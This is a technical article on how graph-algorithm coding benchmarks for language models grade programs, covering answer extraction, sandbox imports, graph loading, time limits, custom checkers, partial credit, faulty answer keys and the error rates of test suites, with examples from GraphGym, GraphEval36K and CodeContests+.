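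Results from Wang and colleagues suggest how much an extraction rule can affect scores, though they come from GraphGym's text mode, where the grader reads only what the model writes between two answer tags. In this mode, Qwen2.5-72B scored 12.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B, a tenth of its size, scored 16.2%. When the two models wrote programs, the larger one scored 50.1% and the smaller one 29.7%. The larger model also fell behind in a separate test with long prompts. After reading the replies, Wang and colleagues suggested that it gave long, hedged explanations while the smaller one answered directly in the right format. They don't report regrading the replies with a more forgiving rule, so the size of the effect is unknown.

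Another of their comparisons has the same problem. GraphWiz, a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B trained on graph questions, scored 4.2% in text mode, compared with 0.5% for the original model. GraphWiz marks its final answers in its own way, so the researchers converted them to the expected tags before grading, but they counted any untagged reply from the original model as empty. They acknowledge that formatting accounts for part of the gain, and with scores this low it could account for most of it.

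### Importing libraries

The grader runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can't damage the tester's computer. The sandbox needs every library that the program uses, in a suitable version. Older versions of NetworkX, for instance, have no `girth` function, so the one-line solution to the shortest-cycle problem would crash on them.

Some programs depend on imports that the model didn't write. Wu and colleagues print several that use `deque` and `defaultdict` from Python's standard library without showing the imports. LeetCode imports such tools automatically, so a model that has learned from LeetCode solutions may well leave the imports out. These programs would crash in a plain Python sandbox even if the algorithm were correct.

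Some programs crash because of the model's own mistakes. Wang and colleagues retrained GCoder, the model designed to call graph functions, and it scored 16.1% on GraphGym's coding tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained comparison, scored 29.4%. In one of the four settings, GCoder's programs crashed about 424 times, and 281 of those crashes came from faulty calls, many of them to functions that NetworkX doesn't have, such as `nx.is_triangle_free`. A failing grade is fair because the program doesn't work. But the model had often identified a relevant property of the graph and then invented a name for the function that computes it, which is more a failure of memory than of algorithmic reasoning.

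### Loading the graph

GraphGym's two versions of each coding task, with the graph in the prompt or in a file, give very different scores. Over 15 models, the average exact match, meaning the share of fully correct answers, was 39.0% with the graph in the prompt and 63.1% with a file. All 15 models did better with the file. The gap depends almost entirely on the size of the graph:

| Nodes | Graph in a file | Graph in the prompt |
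|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| 100 | 69.3% | 50.4% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 21.1% |
| 10,000 | 43.6% | 11.5% |

Both figures for 10,000 nodes are lower than they should be. Only 118 of the 202 tasks have a graph of that size, because the graph generator timed out or failed on the others. Wang and colleagues appear to count the missing graphs as failures. This affects both columns equally, so it doesn't explain the gap.

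In the scoring used for these figures, the grader passes the graph to the model's `solve` function, even if the graph was also in the prompt. A function that works in one version therefore works in the other, so the difficulty of the algorithms can't explain the gap either. The versions differ in how much text the model has to handle before and while it writes the function.

Some prompts were too long. DeepSeek-V3.2's context window, the limit on prompt and reply together, is about 131,000 tokens, and many of the largest graphs exceed it. But the gap is already wide at 100 nodes, where most prompts fit easily. At that size, Gemma 4 31B fell from 82.1% with a file to 42.1% with the graph in the prompt. Only 25 of its 404 runs ended without a result to grade, and 18 of those had no graph, so most of the drop must come from replies that the grader could process but marked wrong.

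The two versions also rank models differently. Gemma beat Qwen2.5-72B by 74.3% to 61.8% when the graph was supplied in files, but trailed it by 36.0% to 38.3% when the graph was in the prompt. A tester who used only the prompt version would have concluded that Qwen was slightly better at writing graph programs, when Gemma was clearly better at that and worse at handling a long list of edges.

#### Copying the graph into the program

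Wang and colleagues also tried stricter grading, in which they ran the model's whole program, including the part that sets up the graph. A program passed only if it reconstructed the graph exactly and gave the right answer. Models reconstructed the graph in 54.5% of cases on average, and the average score fell from 39.0% to 24.5%.

A simple calculation shows why exact copying is so hard. Suppose a model copies each edge correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it copies all $m$ edges correctly is $0.999^m$. GraphGym's graphs have about 18 edges on average at 10 nodes, 881 at 100 nodes and 7,360 at 1,000 nodes, which gives

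$$0.999^{18} \approx 98\%, \qquad 0.999^{881} \approx 41\%, \qquad 0.999^{7360} \approx 0.06\%.$$

Larger graphs are also too long to fit in a reply. The average 1,000-node graph has 7,360 edges, and each edge takes about six tokens to write out, going by Wang and colleagues' estimates of prompt length. Copying the whole graph would take about 44,000 tokens, but replies were usually limited to 8,192, so no model could have done it, however well it understood algorithms.

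The fall from 39.0% to 24.5% is only a rough measure of how much copying lowers scores. Gemma scored 37.8% under the stricter grading and 36.0% under ordinary grading, which is impossible if both cover the same runs, since the stricter grading only adds a requirement. The rates for reconstructing the graph probably leave out runs in which the model gave no reply.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers chose 12 tasks and enlarged the graphs until the prompt filled a tenth, a quarter, a half or nearly all of each model's context window. With the graph in the prompt, the average score over six models fell from 75.6% on 10-node graphs to 52.8% at a tenth of the window and 11.8% when the window was nearly full. With the same graphs in files, it fell only from 73.2% to 64.6%.

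Several models spent their whole reply copying edges and never finished the program. Gemma's score dropped to 25.0% with a tenth of the context window filled and to zero with a quarter filled. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes skipped the copying and wrote only the `solve` function, and it still scored 50.0% with the window nearly full. Each of these scores comes from just 24 runs, and a nearly full window leaves little space for a reply. Still, the difference between the two models seems to come mainly from whether they copied the graph, which was unnecessary.

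The version with a file is therefore the better test of algorithmic skill. It is also closer to ordinary programming, where programmers don't normally type a network of 1,000 nodes into the source code. GraphEval36K avoids the problem because its test graphs never appear in the prompt.

### Time and memory limits

A program may contain an endless loop, so the grader needs a time limit. The limit also determines whether a slow algorithm counts as correct, but only if the graphs are large enough for a slow algorithm to exceed it.

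Suppose the task is to decide whether a sparse graph contains a cycle. One search through the whole graph is enough, and it takes a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes, $n$. A wasteful program might start a new search from every node, which takes about $n^2$ steps. If each step takes a millionth of a second, the times are as follows, with a cubic algorithm added for comparison:

| Steps | 200 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
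|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 0.0002 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| $n^2$ | 0.04 seconds | 100 seconds |
| $n^3$ | 8 seconds | 11.6 days |

GraphGym's time limit is 60 seconds. On 200 nodes, the largest graph size in GraphEval36K, all three programs would finish within it, and a grader that checks only the output would give them the same grade. On 10,000 nodes, only the linear program would pass.

Memory limits work the same way. A program that stores a distance for every pair of nodes needs $n^2$ entries. At eight bytes each, these entries take 0.3 megabytes for 200 nodes and 800 megabytes for 10,000, which exceeds the limit in many sandboxes.

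GraphGym has graphs of 10,000 nodes, which should expose slow programs, but most of the timeouts that Wang and colleagues describe were probably caused by missing graphs. They attribute most of the failures at that size, when the graph is in a file, to programs that ran out of time. However, 84 tasks have no graph of 10,000 nodes, and each task has two descriptions, so 168 of the 404 runs lack a graph. No model has more than 168 failed runs at that size. The same holds at 1,000 nodes, where 32 runs lack a graph and no model has more than 32 failures, and at 100 nodes, where both numbers are 18.

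Without those runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.0% on graphs of 10,000 nodes, almost the same as its 87.3% on graphs of 10 nodes, so the time limit can't have lowered its score much. One likely reason is that the benchmark had already excluded the tasks with the slowest algorithms at this size, because its own code couldn't handle them either.

### Grading programs by speed

A time limit shows only whether a program is fast enough. Barati Nia, Dindoost and Bader (2025) measured speed directly in *Evaluating Efficiency and Novelty of LLM-Generated Code for Graph Analysis*. They gave eight models the source code of existing programs for counting the triangles in a graph and asked each model for the fastest C routine it could write. They checked whether the code compiled and counted correctly, and recorded its running time and memory use.

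All eight programs compiled, and five counted correctly. Those five would contribute equally to a pass rate. The table gives the running times, in seconds, of three of them and of one of the human-written programs.

| Nodes | Claude 4 Sonnet Extended | o4-mini-high | Claude 4 Sonnet | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |
| 1,024 | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
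| 16,384 | 0.022 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 0.026 |
| 262,144 | 0.62 | 4.7 | 193 | 0.72 |

Every program finished in less than a thousandth of a second on 64 nodes, but on 262,144 nodes the slowest took about 300 times as long as the fastest. A large test graph can also reveal a bad design choice that smaller ones don't. OpenAI's o3 wrote a program that chose between two existing routines based on the size of the graph. The program took 0.03 seconds on 16,384 nodes and 1.1 seconds on 32,768, a 35-fold increase for a graph twice as large.

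These times are averages over ten runs on a single core of a supercomputer. The hardware matters whenever a program is close to the time limit. Claude 4 Sonnet's program took 56 seconds on 131,072 nodes, so it would pass with a 60-second limit, but on a machine 10% slower it would take 62 seconds and fail.

In a second experiment, Barati Nia and colleagues removed the existing algorithms and asked for programs for six problems, including triangle counting and finding a graph's diameter. A program had to compile, pass every test and finish in an acceptable time. Claude 4 Sonnet Extended managed this for five of the six problems and Grok 3 for three. For each success, the researchers then awarded a score of

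$$\frac{1}{t \cdot m},$$

where $t$ is the program's running time divided by that of the fastest program for the same problem, and $m$ is its memory use divided by the lowest. They added up the scores over the six problems. Claude received 3.11 and Grok 2.84, a much smaller lead than five successes to three. One of Claude's correct programs took 12 times as long as the fastest and used 32 times as much memory as the leanest, so it earned 0.003, practically the same as a wrong program. The score also depends on the competition, since a new, faster entry would lower everyone else's result.

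Running time means little unless the program is correct. Barati Nia and colleagues gave no running times for the three programs that miscounted. Wu and colleagues warn that code may run faster because it produces wrong answers. This probably happened in their tests on complete graphs, where Claude 3 Sonnet's programs had the shortest running time of all the models but the lowest pass rate, at 33%. A program can finish sooner by stopping before it has the right answer, so the speed ranking in GraphEval36K is weak evidence of which model writes efficient code.

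### Reading the output

Finally, the grader reads the program's result and compares it with the stored answer. If the sandbox returns the result as text, its format can change. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, turns Python's tuples into lists and numeric dictionary keys into text, so a correct `{0: 3}` comes back as `{"0": 3}`. Debugging output from the program can also end up in front of the answer.

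GraphGym's grading scripts convert the output to the expected type before comparing. The researchers checked these scripts against the reference solutions, so each script accepts its reference solution's format. Another program might return the same answer in a slightly different form, and this check doesn't show whether the script would accept it.

Other outputs are wrong for reasons that have little to do with graphs. Wu and colleagues print several models' programs for the problem about a row of houses with one extra street, which asks how many pairs of houses are at each distance. With five houses and an extra street between houses 2 and 4, the expected output is [10, 8, 2, 0, 0], meaning ten pairs at distance 1, eight at distance 2 and two at distance 3, with each pair counted in both directions.

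| Program by | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about $n^2$ | [0, 5, 4, 1, 0] |
| GPT-4 | about $n^2$ | [5, 4, 1, 0] |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | about $n^3$ | [10, 8, 2, 0, 0] |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 found every distance correctly, and with faster methods than Claude's, but both counted each pair only once. GPT-4o also started its list at distance 0, and GPT-4 made its list one entry too short. Failing their programs is correct because the output is wrong, but a reader who sees only the failed test cases would assume that the two models couldn't find shortest paths.

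Two of the programs that miscounted in the triangle study almost certainly found every triangle in the largest graph but failed to correct for counting each one more than once. The graph has 101,930,789 triangles. DeepSeek-R1's program reported exactly twice that number and Gemini 2.5 Flash's exactly three times.

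## Answer keys, and tasks with more than one correct answer

The simplest way to grade a program's output is exact match, which accepts an output only if it equals the stored answer. This works for the length of the shortest cycle, because a graph has only one such length. It fails on many tasks that ask for an order, a path or a set of nodes, because several outputs can be correct.

### Two correct orders for one graph

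Take a degree with four courses, a, b, c and d, and these prerequisites:

a→b, a→c, b→d, c→d

A student must start with a and finish with d, but can take b and c in either order. The graph therefore has two topological orders, abcd and acbd. If the stored answer is abcd, exact match rejects acbd.

The two standard algorithms can produce different orders here. Kahn's algorithm removes a, then b and c, then d, which gives abcd. A depth-first search goes from a to b to d, then back to a and on to c. It finishes the nodes in the order d, b, c, a, which reverses to acbd. Which correct program passes then depends on which algorithm the reference solution uses.

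Storing every correct order is rarely possible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, a large set of contest problems with regenerated tests, point out that a DAG with $n$ nodes can have up to $n!$ topological orders. For 20 nodes, the smallest size in GraphEval36K, that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. (This team is not the one behind GraphGym.)

### Checking the output directly

A custom checker avoids the problem. It is a short program that takes the input graph and the output and tests whether the output meets the conditions of the task. For a topological order it has three steps:

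1. Check that the list contains every node exactly once.
2. Record the position of each node in the list.
3. For every edge u→v, check that u comes before v.

The order acbd passes, but abdc fails because the edge c→d points backwards. The checker looks at each node and each edge once, so even a graph of 10,000 nodes takes a fraction of a second. Without the first step, a program could pass by leaving out the nodes it can't place.

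The same approach works for other tasks with ties:

| Task | Example of a tie | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | a–b–d and a–c–d have the same length | The path has the right ends, every step is an edge, and the total length equals the shortest distance |
| Minimum spanning tree | In a triangle with equal weights, any two edges will do | The output has n−1 edges of the graph, they connect all the nodes, and their total weight equals the minimum |
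| Colouring with as few colours as possible | Swapping red and blue gives another correct answer | Every node has a colour, the two ends of each edge differ, and the number of colours equals the minimum |

Ties can be extremely common. In a complete graph of 10 nodes with equal weights, there are 100 million minimum spanning trees.

### Valid answers and optimal answers

Most conditions in the table concern whether an answer is valid, and the checker can test them by reading the output and the graph. The last condition in each row is that the answer is optimal, which depends on how it compares with every other possible answer.

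For some tasks there is a quick proof of optimality. Let $d(v)$ be the claimed shortest distance from the start $s$ to node $v$, and let $w(u,v)$ be the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$. Suppose that

$$d(s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad d(v) \le d(u) + w(u,v) \text{ for every edge } u \to v.$$

Adding these inequalities along any path from $s$ to $v$ shows that the path is at least $d(v)$ long, so the program's path is a shortest path if its length is exactly $d(v)$. A spanning tree is minimum if each edge outside the tree weighs at least as much as every edge on the tree's path between that edge's endpoints.

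Nobody knows a comparably fast way to test whether a colouring uses as few colours as possible. A program can check a colouring with four colours in one pass over the edges, but it may need an exhaustive search to show that three colours are not enough.

A checker usually compares the objective value of the output with the optimum found by the reference solution. Wang, Liu and colleagues print an example for a problem about a garden divided into squares of flowers. The program must cover several important squares with concrete and connect them by concrete paths, while destroying as few flowers as possible. Different plans can reach the same minimum, so the checker recounts the destroyed flowers, compares the total with the reference solution's minimum, and checks that the plan covers and connects the important squares.

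If the program's total is below the reference minimum, the checker reports an error in the answer key. This is a good safeguard, since a valid plan with a lower total would prove the reference solution wrong. But the checker compares totals before it tests whether the plan is valid. A program that covers the important squares without connecting them can easily get below the minimum, and the checker would wrongly report an error in the key. Testing validity first would fix this.

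### Mistakes in checkers

A checker can grade a wrong program as correct (a false accept) or a correct program as wrong (a false reject).

According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces accept several answers. They had a language model produce the checkers for their 11,690 problems. The model looks for hints in the problem statement, such as permission to output any solution, and writes a custom checker if it finds that several answers are possible. Otherwise, it chooses from a set of ready-made comparisons. One of these allows an error of $10^{-6}$, because two correct programs can differ in the last decimal place even when the answer is unique.

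The team tests each checker by giving it the sample output from the problem statement as both the program's output and the reference answer. If the checker rejects it, the model has to revise the checker. The team says the most common serious error is rejecting correct answers to problems that have more than one. This test is poorly suited to finding that error, because a checker that accepts only exact matches would always pass.

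The older CodeContests collection, on which CodeContests+ is based, had no custom checkers. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran its tests on 1.72 million contestants' programs, written for 10,166 problems and already known to be right or wrong. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of custom checkers and to invalid test inputs. About a third of the generated inputs broke the rules of their problem, as a graph with a cycle would in a task on topological sorting. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, so it is unclear how many of the 4,000 problems a checker alone would have fixed.

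*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests checkers more aggressively. A language model generates a wrong output that looks right, to see whether the checker accepts it, and unusual correct outputs that a rigid checker might reject. If the checker misjudges either kind, the model repairs it. But an output the model labels correct may be wrong, and the repair would then make the checker worse. The researchers therefore keep these examples very small, make the model derive the answer step by step, and have a second model review the result.

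Human experts had to write or repair the checker or the input validator in fewer than 5% of cases. Most of these were difficult problems whose output is itself hard to check. Shi and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes. A tester can sometimes avoid this difficulty by asking for more output. If the program also has to list which node corresponds to which, the checker only has to rename the nodes and compare the edges.

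### Making the answer unique

Many testers avoid custom checkers by choosing tasks with only one correct answer. The easiest way is to ask for a number. One LeetCode problem in GraphEval36K involves dividing the nodes into numbered groups so that every edge joins two consecutive groups. If there is more than one group, reversing the numbering gives another valid division. But the program only has to return the largest possible number of groups, so there is one correct answer.

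Wu and colleagues don't describe any custom checkers for GraphEval36K, and the problems they print don't need any, because each asks for a number, a true-or-false value or a list in a fixed order. LeetCode also has graph problems that accept any valid order, and if some of these are among the benchmark's 40 problems, exact match would reject correct answers. This probably didn't happen often in the topological sorting category, where three of the models passed more than 80% of the test cases. Random DAGs of 20 to 200 nodes usually have a huge number of valid orders, so programs would be unlikely to score that high if they had to reproduce one particular order.

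Asking for a number makes the task easier to grade but also changes it. A program that returns the length of a shortest path doesn't have to reconstruct the path. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason scores for the "same" task differ between datasets, since only some require the path.

Another option is a tie-breaking rule, such as asking for the topological order that comes first alphabetically. In the example, only abcd is then correct. A program can follow this rule by running Kahn's algorithm and always removing the alphabetically first node available. Exact match now works, but a program that returns acbd fails for breaking the rule, even though acbd is a valid topological order. The problem statement has to include the rule. Otherwise, a program that sorts the graph correctly passes only if it happens to return the same order as the reference solution.

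The language model that rates GraphGym's tasks for clarity also rates the uniqueness of each answer from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues drop any task that scores below 3. This cut-off is lenient, because a task with a "usually unique" answer and "rare ambiguity" scores 3 and stays in the benchmark. How often ambiguity occurs depends on the graphs, and 78% of GraphGym's 10-node graphs have no weights, which makes ties between paths more likely.

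To test the judge, two people with a background in graph algorithms scored 20 of the combined tasks. On uniqueness, the judge's agreement with each of them was 0.966, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the judge scores uniqueness as people do, but it doesn't show that the answers are unique on the test graphs.

A program could find that out. For shortest paths, let $\sigma(v)$ be the number of shortest paths from the start to $v$. Then $\sigma(s) = 1$, and for every other node

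$$\sigma(v) = \sum_{u:\ d(u) + w(u,v) = d(v)} \sigma(u).$$

In the four-course graph, $\sigma(b)$ and $\sigma(c)$ are both 1, so $\sigma(d) = 2$, and the tester knows there is a tie. The test is simpler for a topological order, which is unique exactly when each node in it has an edge to the next.

For topological sorting, discarding every graph with a tie would leave only very unusual graphs, because a DAG with only one topological order must contain a path through all its nodes. A custom checker is better because it lets the tester keep ordinary graphs.

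### Partial credit

Exact match gives a list with one wrong element the same score as an empty list. GraphGym therefore also reports partial credit, which measures how similar the output $\hat{y}$ is to the stored answer $y$. A single number or true-or-false value still scores 0 or 1. For a list, the score is the share of positions that match:

$$s(\hat{y}, y) = \frac{\text{number of positions } j \text{ where } \hat{y}_j = y_j}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|, 1)}$$

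For a set, it is the number of elements in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$s(\hat{y}, y) = \frac{|\hat{y} \cap y|}{|\hat{y} \cup y|}$$

For a dictionary, such as one that gives each node's colour, the score is the number of matching entries divided by the size of the larger dictionary.

The table applies these formulas to the four-node example. The last two tasks ignore the direction of the edges. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edges between them.

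| Task | Stored answer | Output | Correct? | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological order | [a, b, c, d] | [a, c, b, d] | Yes | 0.5 |
| | | [a, b, d, c] | No | 0.5 |
| | | [a, b, c] | No | 0.75 |
| | | [x, a, b, c, d] | No | 0 |
| Largest independent set | {a, d} | {b, c} | Yes | 0 |
| | | {a} | No | 0.5 |
| Colouring with two colours | a and d red, b and c blue | a and d blue, b and c red | Yes | 0 |
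| | | All four red | No | 0.5 |

Partial credit does not solve the problem of multiple correct answers, and can make it worse by ranking wrong outputs above correct ones. Under GraphGym's formulas, a correct order gets half marks and an incomplete one gets more. A correct colouring gets nothing, while a program that colours every node red gets half. GraphGym's filter should have removed most tasks of this type, so this probably has little effect on its own scores, but the formulas would be a poor choice for a benchmark without such a filter.

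Scoring lists by position is a problem even when the answer is unique. One extra element at the front moves all the others out of place, so [x, a, b, c, d] scores 0, while [a, b, c, d, x] would score 0.8. GPT-4o's program for the row of houses, which returned [0, 5, 4, 1, 0] instead of [10, 8, 2, 0, 0], would score 0.2, and only because both lists end in zero.

A more useful way to score optimization tasks would be to check that the output is valid and then compare it with the optimum. If the shortest route is 5 km, a valid 6 km route would score 5/6 and an invalid route would score 0.

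### Wrong answer keys

All these methods depend on a reference solution at some point, and reference solutions can be wrong. When people tested the programs that DeepSeek-V3 first wrote as reference solutions for GraphGym, Wang and colleagues found that about 20% had errors, which would have made the answer keys for those tasks unreliable. The model then revised the faulty programs until they passed.

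People checked the reference solutions on simple test cases, so some errors may have survived. There can't be many in the classical tasks with small graphs, where the best models scored 97.8%, unless those models make the same mistakes as the reference solutions. Scores on the combined tasks are too low to rule out many errors there. Any surviving error would penalize correct programs and reward programs that make the same error, which might help the four DeepSeek models in the comparison.

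Experienced problem setters make mistakes too. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention that a problem in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, had an incorrect test case.

#### The Hamiltonian paths in GraphWiz

Hu and colleagues found wrong answers in the test set of GraphWiz, the Llama 2 model trained on graph questions. In one task, the model must say whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path, which visits every node exactly once. One of the graphs has nodes 0 to 4 and the edges 0–1, 0–3, 0–4, 0–2, 1–3 and 3–4. Its stored answer is "No", although 2–0–1–3–4 is a Hamiltonian path.

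The program that produced the answers extends a path one node at a time and should go back and try another route when it gets stuck. Starting from node 0, it might go to 1, 3 and 4. Node 2 is now out of reach, so the function returns the text "No path found". The previous step checks only that the result is not `None`, Python's empty value. The text passes this check, so the program returns it as the final answer without trying another route or starting node, even though a valid path exists that starts or ends at node 2. Returning `None` after a dead end would fix the error.

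The mistake affects only the "No" answers. Any path the program finds is real, so every "Yes" is right, but a "No" may mean only that the first attempt failed. If the benchmark had asked for the path itself, a checker could have revealed the mistake by confirming valid paths in graphs that supposedly had none. Trying all 120 orders of the five nodes would also have exposed it.

#### Other faulty keys

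GraphWiz also has a task on finding a small pattern inside a larger graph. According to Hu and colleagues, the task is defined as subgraph isomorphism, but the code calls a NetworkX function for subgraph monomorphism. In NetworkX, isomorphism requires the matching nodes to have exactly the pattern's edges among themselves, while monomorphism allows extra edges. A path of three nodes therefore occurs in a triangle under monomorphism but not under isomorphism. Here the errors go the other way, with some answers given as "Yes" that should be "No". The mistake is easy to make, since many textbooks use "subgraph isomorphism" for what NetworkX calls monomorphism.

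GraphInstruct, another set of graph questions, has a minimum spanning tree task that leaves out the edge weights, so nobody could answer it reliably. It also has at least one wrong answer for PageRank, a measure of a node's importance based on the links it receives. That question gives a graph of five nodes and asks which has the highest value after three rounds of calculation. The stored answer is node 1, but the three rounds give about 0.23 for node 2, 0.16 for node 0 and 0.14 for node 1, so the right answer is node 2, as Hu and colleagues say.

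They corrected the two GraphWiz test sets before using them. Their method, Simple-RTC, still scored only 42.3% on Hamiltonian paths in the corrected GraphWiz set, compared with 100% in NLGraph and GraphInstruct. Guessing between "Yes" and "No" would usually do better than 42.3%. GraphWiz has larger graphs, and finding a Hamiltonian path can take exponentially long, so many programs probably ran out of time and gave no answer. Wrong answers that survived the correction could also have lowered the score. Reporting timeouts and wrong outputs separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

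## Whether the test inputs catch wrong programs

Even with a correct answer key and a sound checker, a wrong program passes unless at least one test graph triggers its mistake.

### A bug that most graphs miss

GPT-4o's shortest-cycle program searches from every node but stops each search at the first loop it finds. Wu and colleagues print four small graphs for this problem. The program is right on three of them and wrong on the fourth, the six-node graph with the edges 4–2, 5–1, 5–0, 0–3, 5–2, 1–4, 1–3 and 3–4. The answer there is 3, because of the triangle 1–3–4, but the six searches find these loops:

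| Start | First loop found | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–5–1–3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1–5–2–4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2–4–1–5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3–0–5–1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4–2–5–1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5–1–3–0 | 4 |

The searches from nodes 1, 3 and 4 would each have found the triangle if they had checked one or two more neighbours. The result also depends on the order of the edges in the input, which determines the neighbour each search checks first. If the list starts with the triangle's three edges, the program returns 3 for the same graph.

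On a complete graph, the program is always right. A search from any node first records that every other node is at distance 1. It then examines the first of these nodes, finds an edge to another node at distance 1, and reports a loop of length 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. This is the correct answer for every complete graph of three or more nodes, so adding more such tests would not expose the bug.

Many other graphs don't expose it either. When a search examines a node at distance $d$ from the start, any loop it closes has length $2d+1$ or $2d+2$, so stopping early makes the answer at most one too high. The program is right whenever the graph has no cycle or its shortest cycle has even length. When the shortest cycle has odd length, the program can fail only if every node on that cycle also lies on a cycle exactly one edge longer.

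In a graph with triangles, the program is right as long as at least one node forms a triangle with the first neighbour on its list. GraphEval36K's Erdős–Rényi graphs have 103 nodes and 825 edges on average, so about 15.7% of the possible edges are present. The chance that a given edge belongs to a triangle is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.157^2)^{101} \approx 92\%.$$

The program fails on such a graph only if at least 52 different edges are all among the other 8%, which practically never happens. GraphEval36K has about 1,175 test graphs for each undirected problem, and this program would probably pass nearly all of them.

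### Test suites as classifiers

Here, a test suite accepts a program if it passes every test and rejects it otherwise, so a tester can measure the suite's errors like those of a medical test. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects.

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's programs are correct. The accepted programs consist of $p \cdot TPR$ correct ones and $(1-p)(1-TNR)$ wrong ones, so

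$$\text{observed pass rate} = p \cdot TPR + (1-p)(1-TNR).$$

With $p = 0.5$, $TPR = 0.95$ and $TNR = 0.8$, the observed pass rate is 0.475 + 0.1 = 0.575, which is 7.5 percentage points too high. With the same $TPR$ and $TNR$, a model whose programs are all wrong scores 20%, and one whose programs are all correct scores 95%. Scores are too high for models with a true rate below 80% and too low for models above it.

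For two models with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (p_1 - p_2)(TPR + TNR - 1).$$

The last factor is 0.75 in the example, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5 points. Models with true rates of 50% and 60% would score 57.5% and 65%.

This calculation assumes that the suite catches the same share of both models' wrong programs and rejects the same share of their correct ones. If the weaker model makes subtler mistakes and the suite catches only 60% of them, its score rises to 67.5% and it overtakes the stronger model. If the stronger model makes the subtler mistakes instead, and the suite catches 60% of those, its score rises to 73% and the gap grows to 15.5 points.

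### Invalid inputs

In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues published EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, who built CodeContests+, EvalPlus found that two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, accepted many wrong programs because they had so few tests. EvalPlus generates more tests by recombining parts of existing inputs.

This method works less well when the input has to obey strict rules. For example, adding the edge d→a to the four-course degree with prerequisites a→b, a→c, b→d and c→d creates a cycle, so no valid order exists. Kahn's algorithm then finds no course to start with and returns an empty list, while a depth-first search that doesn't check for cycles still returns all four courses. Both programs are correct on every input the problem allows, but whichever one's output differs from the reference solution's fails the test.

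The original CodeContests also generated tests by altering existing ones, and about a third of the generated tests were invalid. In the new version, CodeContests+, one language model writes a program that generates inputs, and another writes a validator, a program that checks each input against the rules in the problem statement. The first model has to revise its generator until every input passes. The validator can still let invalid inputs through if the second model overlooks a rule, and CodeContests+ has no automatic way to detect this.

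To compare the old and new tests, the team took up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs per problem from the 1.72 million contestants' programs already described. They then counted the problems on which each suite had a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9. The smallest version of the new suite averages only 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 for the original, but it met both thresholds on over 80% more problems, so the quality of the inputs clearly mattered more than their number.

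The number of tests matters even when the inputs are good. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the ICPC. It used the organizers' own tests, about 32 per problem, after removing any problem whose tests rejected known correct programs. As the number of tests increased, every model plotted scored lower, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest at the time.

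When a program must pass every test, adding tests can't raise its score, so scores could only fall or stay the same. Their decline does show that wrong programs had passed the small test sets. If each test independently has a 5% chance of exposing a particular bug, the bug goes undetected through 17 tests with probability $0.95^{17} \approx 42\%$ and through 64 tests with probability $0.95^{64} \approx 4\%$. But adding tests doesn't help if they are all of a kind that can't expose the bug, as complete graphs can't expose the shortest-cycle bug.

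### Measured error rates

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five test suites, including its own, on the same 7,538 contest problems. The comparison used 13 correct and 13 wrong programs by human contestants for each problem, 195,988 in all. Two of the suites, TACO and HardTests, are other large collections whose tests come from language models. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to the measured rates.

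| Test suite | TPR | TNR | A true 10-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 4.6 points |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 6.0 points |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 6.2 points |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 6.2 points |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | 8.2 points |

Rejecting correct programs was a bigger problem than accepting wrong ones for all five suites. AutoCode did best on both measures, partly because of how it chooses its validators. A language model writes three candidate validators and 40 trial inputs, 10 valid and 30 that break a rule slightly. The system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly.

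Shi and colleagues report very different rates for some of the same suites. On 1,000 problems that can be graded by comparing the output with a stored answer, the original CodeContests had a TPR of 99.0% and a TNR of 76.3%. They had first removed all the invalid inputs, which probably explains most of the difference from AutoCode's figures. Neither correct nor wrong programs could then fail on impossible inputs, so the TPR was much higher and the TNR was lower. Invalid inputs can make a weak suite look strict, which Shi and colleagues call a masking effect. The two teams also used different problems and programs, which may explain part of the difference.

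Graph benchmarks are rarely published with a TPR or TNR for their tests. Wu and colleagues give neither rate for GraphEval36K, although they submitted programs for 17 problems to LeetCode. A tester could estimate both rates by running the same programs on the benchmark's tests and on LeetCode's, treating LeetCode's verdicts as correct.

### Random, exhaustive and adversarial inputs

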